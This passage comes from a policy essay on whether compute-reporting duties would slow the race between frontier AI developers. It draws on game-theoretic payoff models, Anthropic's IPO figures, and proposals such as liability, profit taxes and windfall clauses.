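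The United States and China have so far chosen an arrangement that needs much less transparency. After a summit in September, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a wider dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei (2026) welcomed the channel in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Because each government can decide what to report through it, the channel exposes few secrets but also gives neither side much assurance that the other isn't training a larger model.

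Even a verified limit might not last. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study a related promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They argue that a penalty large enough to make a promise believable today may look trivial once AI has made a country much richer or stronger, and that its leaders' intentions may change. China and the United States could have similar doubts about each other's promises to slow AI development.

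AI Futures Project would therefore start with domestic rules. It argues that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and fewer new methods to steal. The United States could then tighten its limits if China adopted similar ones and relax them if China sped up. To do this, American officials would need to know how fast Chinese developers were moving, information that domestic compute reports can't provide.

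## How much of the incentive to race remains

Even if an official knew exactly how fast every developer was moving, at home and in China, sharing that information wouldn't be enough to end a race. Developers race partly because they don't trust one another to hold back, but also because they want the profit from being ahead, fear the loss from falling behind, and can disregard harm to other people.

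### Four parts of the incentive

The two games in the opening section show how these reasons combine. If its rival paces, a developer gets 3 by pacing too and T by racing. If its rival races, it gets 1 by pacing and 2 by racing. With p again the probability that the rival paces,

gain from racing = p(T − 3) + (1 − p)(2 − 1)

The first term is the profit from being ahead, and the second is the loss the developer avoids by not falling behind. Distrust determines how much weight each term gets. The formula leaves out harm to people outside the two companies.

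In the prisoner's dilemma, where T is 4, a developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to pace or race gains 1 from racing, 0.5 from each term. If reports convince it that its rival will certainly pace, the second term falls to 0 but the first rises to 1. The total gain is unchanged, so the developer still races, though now entirely for profit rather than partly out of fear. In the assurance problem, where T is 2.5, the same reports change the gain from racing from 0.25 to −0.5, so the developer paces.

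By contrast, an expected penalty of 0.6 for racing would reduce the gain from racing in the prisoner's dilemma from 1 to 0.4, whatever the developer believed about its rival, so 40% of the incentive would remain.

| Part of the incentive | If rivals learn what a report contains | If penalties follow from a report |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from being ahead | Unchanged, except that rivals may respond sooner | Smaller |
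| Loss from falling behind | Unchanged | Unchanged, unless rivals face the penalties too |
| Distrust of rivals | Smaller after good news, larger after bad | Smaller, if rivals expect the penalties |
| Disregard of harm to others | Unchanged | Smaller only if the penalty reflects the harm |

### What a developer can win or lose

Anthropic went public in November 2026, and its filings give a rough idea of the first two parts. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, the company's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, then reached $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports $16.96 billion for the third quarter, 47% more than in the second. These figures are fairly reliable because a company is liable to investors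 for false statements in such filings, but they cover only one developer.

Revenue growth of 47% a quarter is about 14% a month. A developer one month behind schedule would therefore earn about 12% less at any given time, or roughly $2 billion on Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. This probably overstates the cost of a delay, since it assumes all the growth depends on new models, and Anthropic's growth had already slowed from about 140% the quarter before.

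Falling behind could be expensive because developers commit to paying for computing power years in advance. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic would owe this money even if its customers left for a stronger rival. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the share sale, so it wouldn't fail immediately.

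The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the opening price briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, though a share price reflects investors' expectations rather than the company's earnings. Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that Meta hopes to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares and that SpaceX has a $40 billion deal to lease AI chips and servers. The same article says investors are growing uneasy about whether such spending will pay off.

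Mowshowitz (2026), in a blog post on Anthropic's prospectus titled *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the company won't pace on its own and expects to lose to rivals unless its AI can improve itself. On the day trading began, however, Dario Amodei promised to pace training and deployment for as long as safety required. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." The six-week delay to Anthropic's next model is some evidence that the company will keep this promise, though a short delay is a much smaller sacrifice than losing the lead.

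### Racing for something with a negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* explains why companies might race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) even when they expect success to leave them worse off. AGI means systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each company in the model divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. Beyond a critical number of companies, they all keep racing even though building AGI has a negative expected value for the company that succeeds.

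Suppose, for example, that AGI has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe, no matter who builds it. If it does, every company loses 10. If it doesn't, the winner of the race gains 10 and the loser gets nothing.

winning: 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2

a rival winning: 0.4 × 0 − 0.6 × 10 = −6

A company that stays out while its rival races gets −6. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, its expected payoff is −4, the average of −2 for winning and −6 for losing. It therefore joins, although both companies would prefer that nobody build AGI.

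A rule that only provided information would have little effect in this model. In equilibrium, each company already predicts correctly how its rivals divide their resources, so it would learn nothing new from a report. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the economists work, competitors should slow down if one company can convincingly commit to a slower, safer approach. A report could help show that the company had kept its commitment, but the company would also have to lose something by breaking it.

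The example is somewhat reassuring. If the company were certain that its rival would stop, it would stop too, because continuing alone would give it −2 and stopping would give it 0. But because of the critical number, success has a negative value only when many companies are competing, and a company would then have to trust many rivals at once. A company left alone could also spend more on safety until success became worthwhile again, so it might slow down rather than stop.

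### Racing for a prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates the incentive to race into parts and estimates the size of each. In its model, each developer chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research and keeps that share throughout the race. The race begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human experts in every scientific field. If any developer causes a catastrophe, all of them lose everything they have. Otherwise, one developer wins a commercial prize, and finishing earlier improves a developer's odds of winning it.

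Slowing down gives safety research more time. Let V be the amount by which a month's delay by all N developers would reduce the total hazard, meaning the hazard rate added up over the race. If only one developer delays, the total falls by V/N. That developer also gives up r, the value of getting its profits a month sooner, and some of its odds of winning. It accepts the delay only if

V/N ≥ r + κπ(N − 1)/N, that is, V ≥ Nr + κπ(N − 1)

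Here π is the prize's share of the industry's final value, and κ measures how much an earlier finish improves the odds. With three developers, r = 0.25%, π = 0.5 and κ = 7.5%, the delay must cut the hazard by

3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 0.5 × 2 = 8.25 percentage points

A rule that slowed everyone equally would not change the odds, so a month's delay would be worthwhile for the industry if it cut the hazard by as little as 0.25 points. The next table shows what happens when each cause of the difference is removed.

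| What developers take into account | Compute spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The prize, and only their share of the hazard | 50% | 75% |
| The prize, and all the hazard their own research adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| No prize for speed, and only their share of the hazard | 0.33% | 12% |
| No prize for speed, and all the hazard (a common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

The condition for accepting a delay has no term for uncertainty about rivals. The developers know what the others will do and race anyway, so information alone doesn't slow them. Even if two of the three were certain that the third had cut its research to 0.06% of compute, they would cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 57%, compared with 6% if all three cut to 0.06%.

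Extra safety work helps less than it might because developers respond by racing harder. If a rule made each developer use 25% of its compute for safety instead of 5%, developers would raise the share used for capability research from 50% to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. A compute report that led officials to demand more safety work could therefore make AI development both safer and faster.

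The percentages are illustrative, and they depend on setting κ so that three developers spend half their compute on research, which already assumes much of the prize's importance. The prize explains 65% of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule in the main version, but about 44% in an alternative version with a 25% probability of catastrophe. Both figures are averages over which cause is removed first.

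The model also rules out one way that information could help. Developers never change their research shares, so they can't punish a rival for speeding up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, fast detection is valuable because developers can threaten such a response. Reports lose their value in this model because nobody can react to them, so the two models don't contradict each other.

If every developer immediately published what it learned about improving AI, none could get ahead, and in the model all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Reporting compute reveals that a rival has a lead but does not remove it. In practice, publication would probably achieve less than in the model, since companies could delay it or keep some research private. It would also help foreign competitors.

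### Measures that change the payoffs

A cap on research compute reduces what a developer can gain by racing, and if it binds every developer, none loses ground to the others by complying. Enforcing it requires detailed reports or inspectors, because the authority has to know how every company divides its compute. A cap on a company's total resources could make AGI less safe. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but UChicago Harris explains that with few competitors they can also make it safer, because companies spend part of them on safety.

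Liability makes a developer pay for harm it would otherwise ignore. In the example with the 60% risk, the expected loss of 6 from a catastrophe is the same whether a company races or stays out, so it doesn't affect the decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the same argument about AGI in general. Suppose the company responsible for the catastrophe also has to pay L. A company that races has a 30% chance of being responsible, so its payoff falls from −4 to −4 − 0.3L. The payoff from staying out is still −6, so the company stays out if L exceeds about 6.7.

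To assign liability, courts would need to establish who caused the harm and how large it was. They wouldn't need compute reports in advance, though a developer's training records could be useful evidence. But no company can pay more than it owns, and there may be no working court after the worst disasters, so liability is better suited to serious but limited harm. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) mentions a lawsuit in which advocacy groups accuse Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. A win for the groups could raise the expected cost of racing before any catastrophe occurs.

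A tax on research compute would need the same information as a cap. A tax on the winner's profits would need only company accounts, and it would also shrink the prize. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, cutting the prize by two-thirds reduces the research share from 50% to about 8% and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. AI Futures Project lists taxes among the possible ways to slow development but doesn't work out a proposal.

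Developers could also agree to share the prize. Under a windfall clause, each promises that if AI brings it extremely large profits, it will give a fixed part of them to good causes. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add such a promise to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which enmity, e, measures how bad a rival's success is compared with a disaster. If the winner gives away a share τ, and d measures in the same way how bad a developer considers those donations, developers behave as if their enmity were

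e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

In the earlier race, enmity is 0.5, the leader is ahead by 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If τ is 0.8 and d is 0.3, enmity effectively falls to 0.13. The leader's safety level, the lead divided by enmity, rises from 0.2 to 0.76, and the chance of disaster falls to 24%. The leader's payoff also rises, from 0.2 to 0.58, because the leader is far more likely to get the prize, even though it keeps less of it.

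Better information about rivals' capabilities can make it easier to agree on a windfall clause. A leader that knows its rival is close expects a dangerous race, so it has more to gain from the clause. Bova and colleagues find that developers often have a stronger reason to join once they know one another's capabilities, although they can have a weaker one when enmity is high or there are many competitors. Disclosure that would by itself make the race more dangerous might therefore help if developers could also agree to a windfall clause.

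The windfall clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no company gives up profits alone. Checking compliance requires financial accounts rather than compute reports, but the clause still depends on the winner paying. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with such a large windfall might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings.

| Measure | What the authority or court must know | Could it work without compute reports? |
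|---|---|---|
| Cap on research compute | How each company divides its compute | Only with inspectors or other measurements |
| Liability | Who caused the harm, and how much | Yes, though records would help |
| Tax on research compute | How much each company uses for research | Only with inspectors or other measurements |
| Tax on the winner's profits | Company accounts | Yes |
| Windfall clause | Company accounts, and who has signed | Yes |

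### Developers outside the duty

A developer that reports may still have to worry about rivals that don't, some of which train below the threshold. Their models are usually weaker, but better methods or material copied from stronger models may bring them close enough to compete. Lowering the threshold would reveal more of these rivals but would also require reports from more companies that pose little danger.

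Reporting requirements are harder to apply to foreign developers. The EU's duty covers foreign companies that sell models in Europe, but not a model that a company uses only in its home country. If an American rule slows domestic developers while a foreign competitor continues, they lose more each month by falling behind, and each has a stronger case for an exemption.

State programmes don't depend on customers, so fines, taxes and profit-sharing give them little reason to slow down. A government can also keep its own programme secret. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a risk of more than 10% of losing control of AI if they considered falling behind a rival state unacceptable. If so, even knowing that the race was extremely dangerous might not stop them.

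### Would domestic duties make a country lose ground?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a prominent advocate of staying ahead of China, argues that superintelligence will bring a decisive economic and military advantage and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake." On this view, a democratic country that slows its own developers may hand that advantage to an authoritarian one.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this argument's account of both the benefits and the costs of racing. The winner might not gain decisive power over the others, while a race would increase the risk of catastrophe, including through nuclear instability, and make safety research less likely to succeed. Cooperation, and perhaps carefully designed deterrence, could also keep a rival from dominating. How persuasive this is depends on whether the rival would cooperate, which a country has to judge without seeing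 much of what the rival is doing.

AI Futures Project argues that the United States has room for some delay. It puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months, and estimates that if American development stopped, China would take longer than that, roughly a year, to catch up because it would have less to copy. Developers could use the time to protect their models from theft, since rapid American progress also helps China if its spies can steal the models. These are rough estimates from a group that favours pacing. If they are right, a purely domestic slowdown could last about a year at most.

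The argument about losing ground is much stronger against a compute cap than against a reporting requirement, because filing a notice takes little time compared with a training run of several months. The greater danger is that spies could steal the training plans that developers report to the authority. The authority can reduce that danger by collecting fewer details, but it would then know less about how fast developers were moving.

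### Would the duties favour incumbents?

Critics such as David Sacks suspect that large developers support regulation because smaller competitors can't afford it. Bueno de Mesquita, one of the economists behind *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, suggests a different self-interested motive. UChicago Harris quotes him as saying that companies may want common rules because the rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. Support for a rule doesn't show which motive a company has, and it may well have both.

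Because more competitors make the race riskier in the model, his co-author Wioletta Dziuda suggests limiting their number and supporting those that remain. This is close to what the critics fear, though its purpose is safety. A model of race risk can't show whether the gain in safety would justify higher prices or the concentration of so much power in a few companies.

Compute reports alone probably do little to protect incumbents. Only a company able to pay tens of millions of dollars for a training run would have to report at 10^26 FLOP, and the paperwork costs little by comparison. Competing with rivals that can raise $81 billion in a single share sale is a far greater obstacle for a newcomer. Rules on how companies use compute could protect incumbents more. If every company may use up to 5% of its compute for research, one with ten times as much compute can do ten times as much research,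 and a newcomer has little chance of catching up. Setting the same absolute limit for every company would avoid this advantage, but companies might then split their research among affiliates, and the authority would have to trace who controlled them.
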